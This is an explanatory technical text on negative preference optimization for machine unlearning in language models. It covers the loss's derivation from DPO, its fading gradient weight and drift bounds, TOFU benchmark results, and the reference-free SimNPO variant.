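Here π_ref is the model before forgetting. Without the chosen response's term, the loss for one example is −log σ(−βR). Since σ(−z) equals 1/(1 + exp(z)), this is the same as log(1 + exp(βR)), and exp(βR) is the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power β. Zhang and colleagues multiply by 2/β and average over the forget set:

NPO loss = (2/β) · average of log( 1 + [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β )

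The factor 2/β makes the first update the same size as in gradient ascent, whatever the value of β. The D2O ablation uses the same loss without this factor, so at β = 0.1 its gradient is 20 times smaller than NPO's. AdamW rescales gradients, which offsets most of this difference when a model trains on the forget loss alone. But if a developer adds a retain loss, the factor affects the balance between the forget and retain losses.

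Before training, R is zero and the loss is (2/β) · log 2, or 13.86 at β = 0.1. As the response becomes less likely, the loss falls towards zero:

| Log ratio R | Change in gradient ascent loss | NPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.86 |
| −10 | −10 | 6.27 |
| −50 | −50 | 0.13 |
| −100 | −100 | 0.0009 |

Lowering the log-ratio from −50 to −100 reduces the gradient ascent loss by another 50 but the NPO loss by only 0.13. Once the model has stopped giving a response, suppressing it further therefore barely reduces the NPO loss.

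The NPO loss has a lower bound of zero, but no model with finite scores can reach it, because the forgotten response would need a probability of zero. Azar and colleagues found the same kind of infinite optimum in DPO when everyone prefers the same response. NPO's labels are always unanimous, since no example favours the forgotten response. β therefore affects only how quickly that response's probability moves towards zero, whereas in DPO with conflicting labels it determines where training would settle.

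A probability of zero is also the wrong target, because a retrained model that has never read about an invented author might still sometimes guess the author's birthplace correctly. Training therefore has to end before the loss reaches its minimum, but the loss doesn't show when to stop.

### What the deletion implies

Zhang and colleagues' only justification for the deletion is that there is no chosen response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe this use of DPO's rejected half as heuristic. The implications below come from analysing the formulas, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim them.

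Deleting the chosen response's term is the same as setting its log ratio to zero. Apart from the factor 2/β, the NPO loss is therefore the DPO loss for a pair in which the rejected response is the one to be forgotten and the chosen response is an imaginary one whose probability never changes.

A real chosen response would add a gradient that raises its own probability. The imaginary one adds no gradient, so the loss doesn't determine where the lost probability should go. Suppose the model should forget A, where the responses A, B and C again have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy with probabilities (0.1, 0.9, 0) has the same NPO loss as one with (0.1, 0, 0.9). DPO can move probability to responses outside the data as a side effect, but in NPO all the lost probability goes to such responses, and the network's existing scores and shared parameters determine which ones gain.

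### The partition function no longer cancels

In DPO, β log Z(x) cancels because it is part of both rewards, but NPO has only one response. If we treat the policy in training as the optimal policy for some reward r, as DPO does, then

βR = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

and the probability inside the NPO loss becomes

σ(−βR) = σ( β log Z(x) − r(x,y) )

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a hypothetical response with a reward of exactly β log Z(x), the term that cancels in DPO, would be preferred to the one being forgotten.

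Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write this quantity out as

β log Z(x) = β log ( average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the reference model's responses )

The term β log Z(x) is a soft average of the rewards, which lies between their ordinary average under the reference model and their maximum. For responses A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ordinary average is 0.70 and the maximum is 2. The soft average is 0.76 at β = 5, 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.84 at β = 0.1. A large β brings it close to the ordinary average, and a small β brings it close to the reward of the best response that the reference model gives with reasonable probability.

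So NPO in effect assumes that every forgotten response has a reward below the reference model's soft average for that prompt. This comparison is coherent, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt shifts both sides equally, but it carries little information when β is small. At β = 0.1, even B is well below the soft average, although its reward of 1 is above the ordinary average.

A method called quantile reward policy optimization makes this more precise. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. These new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function has an exact value that is the same for every prompt:

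Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, the soft average β log Z is 0.77, so a response gains probability only if it has a higher reward than about 77% of the reference model's own responses.

The same formula shows how far NPO departs from the penalised objective behind DPO. The worst possible response has a quantile reward of 0, so its optimal log ratio at β = 0.1 is −0.77/0.1, or −7.7. The optimal policy therefore makes this response about 2,200 times less likely than the reference model does. NPO keeps lowering its probability beyond that point, though more and more weakly. The penalised objective would have the same optimum as NPO only if the response's reward were minus infinity.

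### The guarantee that NPO loses

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, in DPO, a full set of comparisons between responses determines the policy. NPO's data contain only one response per prompt, which is always treated as worse than the same hypothetical alternative. Any reward that scores this response low enough fits the data, regardless of how it ranks the other responses. NPO therefore keeps the form of DPO's loss but not DPO's guarantee of recovering a reward from preferences.

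*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* gives another view of what is missing. In it, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) study training on separate good and bad responses, where a classifier learns to tell the two apart by their implicit rewards. They prove that, for any pair with implicit rewards r_w and r_l,

−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is the classifier's loss, which scores each response separately against zero. The proof takes one line of algebra. With a = r_w and b = −r_l, the right side is the log of

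(1 + exp(−a)) · (1 + exp(−b)) = 1 + exp(−(a+b)) + exp(−a) + exp(−b)

while the left side is the log of the first two terms alone. Pushing the classifier's loss down therefore pushes down a ceiling on the DPO loss, even if no response ever meets its partner.

Up to a constant factor, the NPO loss is the second term of the classifier's loss, −log σ(−r_l), which is not by itself an upper bound on the DPO loss. Suppose the implicit rewards are −3 for a good response and −2 for a bad one, so the model ranks them wrongly. The DPO loss is 1.31, and the classifier's loss is 3.05 + 0.13 = 3.18, which is higher, as the theorem requires. But the term NPO keeps is only 0.13, well below the DPO loss. A model can therefore have a low NPO loss even if training has lowered the probability of a good response more than that of the bad one, relative to the reference model.

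Jung and colleagues also found that the position of zero matters in practice. The plain classifier's loss gave worse chat models than DPO. Moving the zero point to the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad responses improved the results considerably, and in two of four set-ups the models then beat DPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge. NPO has no good responses from which to compute a midpoint. (KTO uses an estimate of the KL divergence where NPO has zero.)

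It is possible to handle Z(x) properly with single responses, but this requires more information than unlearning normally provides. Richemond and colleagues train a second function V(x) to estimate the soft average, alongside the policy, with the loss

loss = ½ · ( r(x,y) − V(x) − βR )²

They prove that the correct policy and the correct soft average are the only joint optimum, provided the data cover every response the reference model could give. Their method beat KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models (older language models) with up to 3 billion parameters. Matrenok and colleagues chose quantile rewards because estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical at the usual β. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

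Both methods need a numerical reward for each response, and an unlearning request doesn't include one. The missing guarantee also matters less for unlearning than for preference training, because nobody is trying to recover people's rewards from a forget set. The practical case for NPO depends on how its gradient behaves.

### The gradient weight

To find the gradient, differentiate (2/β) · log(1 + exp(βR)) with respect to R. The derivative of log(1 + exp(βR)) is β · exp(βR)/(1 + exp(βR)), and the factor 2/β cancels the β in front. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of R is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x). The result is

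∇(NPO loss) = average of W · ∇log π_θ(y|x), where W = 2π_θ(y|x)^β / ( π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β )

NPO's gradient is the same as gradient ascent's, except that each example is multiplied by a weight W = 2σ(βR), which lies between 0 and 2. This weight depends only on how far the probability of the response to be forgotten has moved from its value under the reference model, whereas the weight in DPO depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the rejected and chosen responses.

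Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so W is exactly 1 for every example. (*Simplicity Prevails*, the 2024 paper that introduced SimNPO, criticises this uniform start.) W then falls as the model forgets:

| Log ratio R | W at β = 0.01 | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |
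| −100 | 0.54 | 0.00009 | practically 0 |

W reaches one half when R is about −1.1/β. If an example becomes more likely than under the reference model, perhaps because of updates for other examples, its weight rises above 1 and training reduces its likelihood more strongly.

In the example with A, B and C, one step of gradient ascent lowered A's probability from 0.5 to 0.318. NPO's first step is identical. At β = 1, A's weight is then 2 · 0.318/(0.318 + 0.5), or 0.78, so NPO's second step is smaller than gradient ascent's and lowers A's probability to 0.172 instead of 0.141. The difference is slight after two steps, but it grows with each further step.

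The log ratio R covers the whole response, so the meaning of a value such as −10 depends on the response's length. In a 50-token answer, it means that each token's log probability has fallen by 0.2 on average. A token that had a probability of 0.95 now has about 0.78 and is still the most likely choice. At β = 1, W has dropped to 0.00009, so training has practically stopped on an answer that the model would still give. At β = 0.1, W doesn't become negligible until R is around −50, when the same token's probability is down to about 0.35. Too large a β can therefore leave the answer intact, but lowering it too far gives less protection against collapse.

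Wang and colleagues measured the weights while training Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, over about 60 updates. The average weight fell rapidly from 1 to 0. With larger values of β, the effects of training faded sooner and were smaller overall, as the formula predicts.

They also tested whether the weights favour the right examples. For each forget example, they took the dot product of the gradient for gradient ascent on that example and the gradient of the prediction loss on the data to retain. A strongly negative product means that forgetting the example damages other knowledge. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples with products near zero, which do little damage but also contribute less to forgetting. But examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 were often quite damaging.

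The formula for W doesn't use the retain set, so this helpful pattern must be a by-product. It probably arises because the gradient of a response's log probability grows as the response becomes less likely. Examples that the model has already forgotten would then do the most damage to retained knowledge, and NPO gives these the smallest weights. Wang and colleagues found that NPO still harmed retained knowledge, though less than gradient ascent did, and they recommend adding a KL term on the retain set.

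### Gradient ascent as the limit of small β

As β shrinks, W stays close to 1 for longer, and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1. For small z, the logarithm expands as

log(1 + exp(z)) = log 2 + z/2 + z²/8 − …

Setting z = βR and multiplying by 2/β gives the NPO loss for one example:

(2/β) · log 2 + R + βR²/4 − …

The leading term grows without bound as β goes to zero, but it doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect training. If we subtract it, only R remains in the limit. R is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is the gradient ascent loss plus a constant, since the reference model is frozen. The gradients also agree in the limit, because the factor 2σ(βR) goes to 2σ(0) = 1.

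At β = 0.01 and R = −10, the terms shown add up to 138.63 − 10 + 0.25 = 128.88, which matches the exact loss to two decimal places. The 0.25 term is the remaining difference from gradient ascent. It is positive and grows with the square of R, so it is the first sign of the loss levelling off.

The limit applies to a fixed model. For any β above zero, W still falls towards zero if the log ratio becomes negative enough. At β = 0.01, however, W halves only when the log ratio reaches −110, so a run that ends before then is effectively gradient ascent.

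At the other extreme, a very large β turns the loss into 2R when R is positive and zero when R is negative. Training would then stop lowering a response's probability as soon as it fell slightly below its probability under the reference model. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference in a run of normal length, much as in DPO. The mechanism differs because NPO has no finite optimum for β to move. The factor 2/β also prevents a smaller β from weakening the first updates, an effect Kruzhilov measured in DPO.

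### How fast the model drifts

A simplified calculation shows what the fading weight does over a long run. Suppose every step of gradient ascent lowers a response's log ratio by 1. After t steps, the log ratio is −t. An NPO step lowers it by W instead. If u is the total fall so far, then W = 2/(1 + exp(βu)), and treating the steps as continuous time gives

du/dt = 2 / (1 + exp(βu))

The solution satisfies

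u + (exp(βu) − 1)/β = 2t

For large t the exponential dominates, so u is approximately (1/β) · log(2βt). The fall still has no limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps:

| Steps | Log ratio, gradient ascent | Log ratio, NPO with β = 0.1 | Log ratio, NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −7.9 | −2.9 |
| 100 | −100 | −29.0 | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −52.8 | −7.6 |
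| 10,000 | −10,000 | −76.0 | −9.9 |

Once W is small, training for ten times as many steps lowers the log ratio by about another 23 at β = 0.1, or 2.3 at β = 1. The stopping point therefore matters much less under NPO. Stopping ten times too late may do little harm, whereas it is disastrous under gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove a rigorous version of this result, their Theorem 2, for logistic regression. The model has a parameter vector θ and gives an input x the label 1 with probability σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where ⟨x, θ⟩ is the inner product. The forget set contains n inputs x₁ to xₙ with their labels, and plain gradient descent with step size η minimises either loss. The distance from the starting point θ₀ after t steps is

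D(t) = √( Σᵢ ⟨xᵢ, θ_t − θ₀⟩² )

This measures how much the model's scores have changed on the forget set. The theorem gives bounds with positive constants c₁ to c₅, which don't depend on t or n:

- Under gradient ascent, D(t) lies between c₁ηt/√n and c₂ηt/√n.
- Under NPO with η at most 1, D(t) lies between c₃√n · log(1 + c₄ηt/n) and c₃√n · log(1 + c₅ηt/n).

Drift therefore grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's divergence as exponentially slower because the number of steps needed to reach a given distance grows exponentially with that distance.

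The theorem assumes that the inputs and the starting parameters have bounded lengths and that there are no more forget examples than parameters. It also assumes that the inputs are linearly independent and nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two different inputs is at most a constant divided by n. This bound keeps the combined effect of all the other examples on an example's score to at most half the effect of its own gradient.

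Each example then behaves almost as if it were alone. Its gradient is its input multiplied by 1 − π_θ(y|x), up to sign. Under gradient ascent, this factor only grows as the model forgets, so every step changes the score by at least a fixed amount. NPO also multiplies the gradient by the weight W, which shrinks roughly like exp(−β × the change in score). Zhang and colleagues compare the updates with a differential equation like the one above and prove by induction that the score stays between two logarithmic curves.

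The theorem supports the explanation of why NPO is more stable, but it can't establish that a transformer will keep its other knowledge. D(t) includes only the forget examples, and the theorem has no retain set or retain loss. It shows that NPO changes the scores of unwanted examples more slowly, but that this leads to less collateral damage is an inference. The theorem also has only two labels, so the question of where lost probability goes doesn't arise, because whatever one label loses, the other gains.

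Near-orthogonality is the least realistic assumption for a language model. The model processes all of TOFU's questions about an author through the same layers and probably represents them similarly. Updates for one question will affect the others, as well as questions about authors the model should remember. Unlearning damages the model through this interference, but the theorem assumes most of it is absent.

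The optimiser also matters. The theorem uses plain gradient descent, while Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If all the weights fell together and stayed low, AdamW would eventually scale the updates back up, and drift would no longer be logarithmic. With the usual settings, this average covers roughly 1,000 steps, so in a 60-step run the large early gradients would still keep later updates small. NPO's protection may therefore depend partly on runs being short.

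*IMU* (2025), which proposes another way of weighting the examples in a forget set, includes a more general analysis that bounds drift for any set of weights. The analysis covers gradient ascent and NPO, but explicitly doesn't rank them by how fast they drift. The claim that NPO drifts more slowly in real language models therefore needs experimental evidence.

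## What the first NPO experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on an artificial classification task and on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. The classification task was small enough that they could compare each model's predictions directly with the retrained model's.

### A small classifier

The artificial task had 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain. Each point was a list of 16 random numbers with a label of 0 or 1. Label 1 was more common in the forget set and label 0 in the retain set. The classifier turned each point into 128 fixed random features, and training adjusted only their weights. The team trained one model on all the data and another on the retain set alone, then ran each unlearning method on the first model for 2,000 steps.

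The first NPO experiments measured the KL divergence between the retrained model's predictions and the unlearned model's on both the forget set and the retain set. Perfect unlearning would bring both distances to zero. The distances started at 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set.

Every method except supervised training on random labels brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. The methods differed more on the retain set. The retain distance kept growing under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss (ordinary training on the retain set), but it rose slowly and then leveled off under NPO with a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss also gave the best trade-off between the two distances. Without a retain loss, NPO still gave a better trade-off than gradient ascent.

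DPO with a retain loss also settled, although its chosen labels were picked at random from the two available. When the chosen label is the one to be forgotten, the two log ratios cancel and the pair has no effect on training. Otherwise, the chosen label is the only other one, which would gain the lost probability under NPO anyway. A random label therefore does little harm when there are only two, but this is weak evidence about DPO on language, where a made-up alternative can be much worse.

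Gradient ascent drifted even though the team had given it a learning rate of 0.0005, a tenth of NPO's, to keep it stable. It also drifted outside the conditions of the drift theorem, which requires at least as many parameters as forget examples. The experiment had 128 trainable weights and 200 forget examples.

### Forgetting fictitious authors

For TOFU, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then ran each unlearning method for 10 epochs, with five random seeds. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response, a version of KTO, and training on "I don't know" answers. They also tested variants with a retain loss or a KL term on the retain set.

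On the 1% task, some of the older methods reached a forget quality above 0.05, the threshold for meaningful forgetting. The three NPO variants scored close to the maximum of 1, with competitive utility. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants passed 0.05. On the 10% task, none of the older methods passed, and only NPO with a retain loss achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping utility largely intact.

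The KTO result suggests that a lower bound on the loss isn't enough. The version of KTO in these experiments uses the NPO loss with an estimate of the KL divergence in place of zero inside the sigmoid. Its loss can't fall below zero either, but KTO still missed the threshold on the 5% and 10% tasks.

### How gradient ascent collapsed

On the 1% task, the team measured the model after every update. Gradient ascent reached its highest forget quality at the sixth update, with or without a retain loss, and then got drastically worse. On the 5% and 10% tasks, its forget quality rose briefly to a peak below 0.05, then fell to a tiny value. In the 5% run, plain gradient ascent also reduced the model's utility to zero and turned its answers into gibberish.

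Forget quality can fall during unlearning because it measures similarity to the retrained model. Before unlearning, the model favours the right answers too strongly. Gradient ascent corrects this but then overshoots, making the right answers far less likely than they are under the retrained model. The statistical test detects that difference as easily as it detects remembered facts.

On the two larger tasks, gradient ascent's forget quality was below the threshold even at its peak, so stopping there would not have been enough. On the 1% task a good stopping point existed, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting it in new cases. A developer also can't find it by monitoring forget quality, because computing that requires the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

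NPO's forget quality instead rose to a plateau within several epochs and stayed there. The learning rate fell steadily after the first epoch, which may have helped flatten the curve, but gradient ascent still collapsed under the same schedule. The KL divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. Some earlier unlearning methods deliberately maximised this divergence, which now looks like a mistake.

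Bounding a model's trainable weights can also prevent a collapse, without changing the loss. According to *Stable Forgetting* (2025), gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients in a transformer's feedforward blocks grow uncontrollably. The paper keeps the gradient difference loss but passes the trainable weights through a bounded function, such as a sine, which stabilised training on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

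### What the models wrote

In the sample answers, models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or produce gibberish. Models trained with DPO or on "I don't know" answers often claimed ignorance of both the authors they were trained to forget and common knowledge. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts, and answered other questions correctly.

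Fluent wrong answers are closer to the goal of imitating the retrained model. That model has learned what a TOFU answer looks like from the data on the remaining authors, so it can generate a plausible one about an author who wasn't in its training data.

### Why the retain loss improved forgetting

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task, keeping the NPO loss weight at 1. Utility rose throughout, as one would expect, but forget quality also rose until the retain weight reached 2, then fell.

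They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. Suppose the right answer says an author's father was a baker, and a wrong one says he was a pilot. The two sentences share most of their words. NPO lowers the probability of the whole right answer, including words that the retrained model would still predict. Training on answers about other authors restores the shared wording but not "baker". If the retain loss is weighted too heavily, however, the NPO loss has too little influence and more of the facts survive.

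The same effect appears in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), which reran NPO on TOFU with five seeds and took the best epoch of each run:

| Task | NPO forget quality | NPO utility | Forget quality with retain loss | Utility with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

On the 10% task, plain NPO passed the forgetting threshold but left a nearly useless model. NPO's fading gradient weight therefore doesn't protect other knowledge by itself when the forget set is large. It slows the damage enough for the retain loss to repair it, whereas the retain loss could not repair the damage from gradient ascent.

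### Forgetting up to 90% of the authors

Zhang and colleagues extended the test to larger shares of the authors. With equal weights on the two losses, NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality passed 0.05 at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 0.001, still far better than the other methods. Raising the retain loss's weight to 5 in the 50% test brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%.

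These last two results are less impressive than they sound. The team reported results with the heavier weights only for NPO, so it's unclear how much those weights would have helped gradient ascent. The truth ratio needs reworded and wrong answers, which the original benchmark provides only for certain questions. So on all the larger tasks, the team measured forgetting on the 20 authors from the 10% task, even when the model was supposed to forget 180.

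The 90% task is also purely a stress test, because fine-tuning the original model for five epochs on the 400 questions left in the retain set would take much less computation than unlearning the other 3,600.

### How much the TOFU results establish

The experiments strongly support the claim that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent. The main comparison plots every method at the epoch with its highest forget quality. Gradient ascent still did worse than NPO, even though this choice favours it by leaving out later epochs, where it looks much worse. The choice also makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because a developer without a retrained model couldn't identify the best epoch.

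The evidence for successful forgetting is weaker, partly because the published values are averages over five seeds. If one run scored 0.30 and the other four scored zero, the average would be 0.06, which counts as a pass.

All the language results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and from facts it learned in a short fine-tuning run, which are probably easier to remove than facts from pretraining. The experiments also measure success by how closely the model resembles a retrained one. That is the right standard for a deletion request, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge may prefer a model that does worse than the retrained one on questions about that knowledge.

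### Reruns on newer models

NPO's lead over gradient ascent has mostly held up on newer Llama models. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, adding a KL term to each. It measured forgetting with a score called forget efficacy, which differs from TOFU's forget quality. Both scores below are percentages.

| Method | 1%: utility / forgetting | 5%: utility / forgetting | 10%: utility / forgetting |
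|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 / 75.0 | 36.3 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 1.9 |
| DPO | 78.5 / 44.2 | 1.7 / 68.5 | 19.5 / 63.6 |
| NPO | 68.2 / 58.9 | 60.0 / 60.8 | 65.5 / 57.5 |

NPO was the only one of these three to do reasonably well on both scores in the larger tasks, but it was no longer the best method available. A refusal-based method called IDK+AP and the paper's own method both beat it on both scores at 5% and 10%, with the paper's method reaching 71.8 and 77.0 at 10%.

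Extraction strength, a different measure, gives a similar result. It measures how much of an answer a model can complete word for word when given its beginning. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), gradient difference and NPO both cut extraction strength from 0.71 to about 0.10 on forgotten answers in the 10% task, using Llama-3.2-1B. On retained answers, it fell from 0.74 to 0.66 under gradient difference but only to 0.73 under NPO. According to an AI judge, reworded questions also recovered less of the forgotten knowledge after NPO than after gradient difference.

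*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025), the most systematic rerun, shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the definition of success. It compared eight methods on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, gave each 27 tuning trials, and scored forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score compares the model with the retrained one under membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in the training data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores.

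| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | – |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When privacy is included in the score, NPO ranks far ahead of gradient difference but well behind SimNPO, which came first. Without privacy, gradient difference comes first of the eight methods. Its forgetting score is 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, so it has suppressed the answers much more than retraining would. The privacy score penalises this excess, as TOFU's forget quality does, so NPO's lead over gradient difference in this test depends on treating excessive forgetting as a failure.

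NPO also forgot too much, with a forgetting score of 0.52, but this may be partly due to the tuning procedure. Dorna and colleagues selected settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. Selecting this way favors settings that cause more forgetting than retraining would.

They also tested the measures themselves, on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. A slightly modified truth ratio separated the two groups better than the other 11 measures. It was less reliable after further training on the forgotten data, when many supposedly unlearned models recovered the facts faster than a model that had never learned them. Extraction strength was the most reliable measure overall.

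That matters for NPO because the two measures can give different results. Wang and colleagues found that NPO had notably higher forget quality than their methods but preserved retained knowledge less well. In their 1% test on Llama-2-7B, NPO lowered TOFU's utility score only from 0.63 to 0.62, while extraction strength on the retained answers fell from 0.83 to 0.48.

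## Removing or replacing the reference model in unlearning

NPO measures how well a model has forgotten a response by comparing the response's current probability with its probability under the reference model, which is the model as it was before unlearning began. In October 2024, Chongyu Fan, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues, including three of NPO's four inventors, argued in *Simplicity Prevails* that this comparison misdirects training. They proposed SimNPO, a loss without a reference model. Since then, some researchers have kept a reference but changed what the loss compares, and others have built a substitute for the reference from the model being trained.

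### Reference model bias

The reference model shows how likely each response was before unlearning, but only the retrained model could show how likely it should be afterwards. Suppose the forget set contains two 20-token answers, one that the model has memorised, with a log probability of −1, and one that it has barely learned, with a log probability of −30. The retrained model would give both about −30, so the log probability of the memorised answer should fall by 29 and that of the other should stay the same. NPO instead pushes both down from their starting values.

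*Simplicity Prevails*, the SimNPO paper, calls this reference model bias. Its 2025 conference version says the bias gives a misleading impression of how well the model has forgotten each example.

"Simplicity Prevails: Rethinking Negative Preference Optimization for LLM Unlearning", which introduced SimNPO, objects that NPO's gradient weight starts at 1 for every example, so training begins as gradient ascent. On TOFU's 5% forgetting task, most of the weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch, and NPO lost more utility in the early epochs than SimNPO did.

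To show that NPO treats examples unevenly, the team split the 5% forget set by answer length. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. This is weak evidence, because forget quality is a p-value and both halves pass the test easily. With 100 questions in each half, the two values correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the cumulative distributions of truth ratios for the unlearned and retrained models, so two questions could account for the difference.

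A second experiment varied how well the model had memorised the answers. The team split the same forget set into two random halves and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set and only one half. They then applied each method to unlearn both halves.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
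| Utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

This difference is much too large to be noise of the same kind. NPO failed on exactly the answers that the model had learned. The forget quality before unlearning was only 0.01, which is puzzling because neither the starting model nor a retrained one had seen the second half, so they should have behaved alike on it. The unlearning request is also unusual, since half of the forget set was never in the training data.

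### Checking the explanation against the formula

The SimNPO paper attributes the failure on memorised answers to NPO's gradient weight, W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β). It concludes that a memorised answer gets a smaller weight because its π_ref, which is in the denominator, is high.

That would be true if π_θ were the same for both kinds of answer. But π_θ starts out equal to π_ref, so a memorised answer has equally high probability under both models. The two probabilities cancel, so every weight starts at 1, as the paper notes in its other objection.

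The formula does support a different version of the argument. The problem is that the weight fades at the same log ratio for every example, however far the answer's probability needs to fall, and not that memorised answers get smaller weights. At β = 0.1, W has dropped to 0.24 when the log ratio reaches −20. The memorised answer then has a log probability of −21, or an average token probability of about 0.35, which is still well above the retrained model's 0.22. The other answer, which the model never knew, has fallen from an average token probability of 0.22 to 0.08.

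Their explanation for answer length also holds only in part. They treat the model as linear, ignore the reference, and calculate how long NPO takes to lower an answer's average token probability to some level. Starting from a probability of 1, the time needed to halve it is

(2^(β|y|) − 1) / (2β|y|²)

where |y| is the number of tokens. When β|y| is small, a longer answer takes less time, which is their conclusion. At β = 0.1, however, the formula gives 0.050 for 10 tokens, 0.038 for 20, 0.062 for 50 and 0.51 for 100. The longest answers are then the slowest to forget, because their log ratios fall quickly and the weight fades early. So NPO does treat answers of different lengths differently, but which ones it favours depends on β.

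### SimNPO

The simplest way to remove the reference would be to set π_ref to zero in the weight. That leaves a constant (2 by the formula, although *Simplicity Prevails* gives it as 1), so the method turns back into gradient ascent. SimNPO instead borrows the reward from SimPO, the reference-free version of DPO, and puts (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) where NPO has β times the log ratio:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) − γ )

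The margin γ also comes from SimPO. In the team's tests, raising γ lowered utility and setting it to zero gave the best balance, so they normally leave it out. The loss for one example is then (2/β) · log(1 + p^β), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|).

Differentiating gives gradient ascent multiplied by a new weight:

W′ = (2/|y|) · p^β / (1 + p^β)

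Since p can't exceed 1, W′ never exceeds 1/|y|. W′ depends on the answer's current probability, not on how far that probability has fallen. The table compares the two weights for the 20-token answers above. It uses β = 2.5 for SimNPO, in the middle of the range the team searched, and multiplies SimNPO's weight by |y| to put both on a similar scale.

| Method | Memorised answer at the start | Barely known answer at the start | Memorised answer at the retrained model's level |
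|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| SimNPO, β = 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SimNPO gives the memorised answer about 20 times the weight of the other answer from the first update, while NPO gives them equal weight. Neither method's weight reaches zero at the right level, so both will overshoot if training goes on for long enough.

Apart from the division by length, SimNPO weights each response as NPO would if the reference model gave every response a probability of 1, so it still compares responses with a fixed reference probability. The value of that probability affects the weight because SimNPO has only one response, whereas in SimPO a constant would cancel between the two responses of a pair.

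Dividing by length has its own effect. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example weighted by 1/|y|. On TOFU, this weighted version combined with a retain loss had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient difference. Some of SimNPO's advantage over NPO may therefore come from the division by length, which NPO could adopt while keeping its reference model. The team didn't include a length-normalized NPO in its comparison of these variants.

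### How SimNPO did on TOFU and on Markov chains

All the methods in this comparison used Llama-2-7B-chat, and NPO and SimNPO both included a retain loss.

| Method | 5%: forget quality | 5%: utility | 10%: forget quality | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

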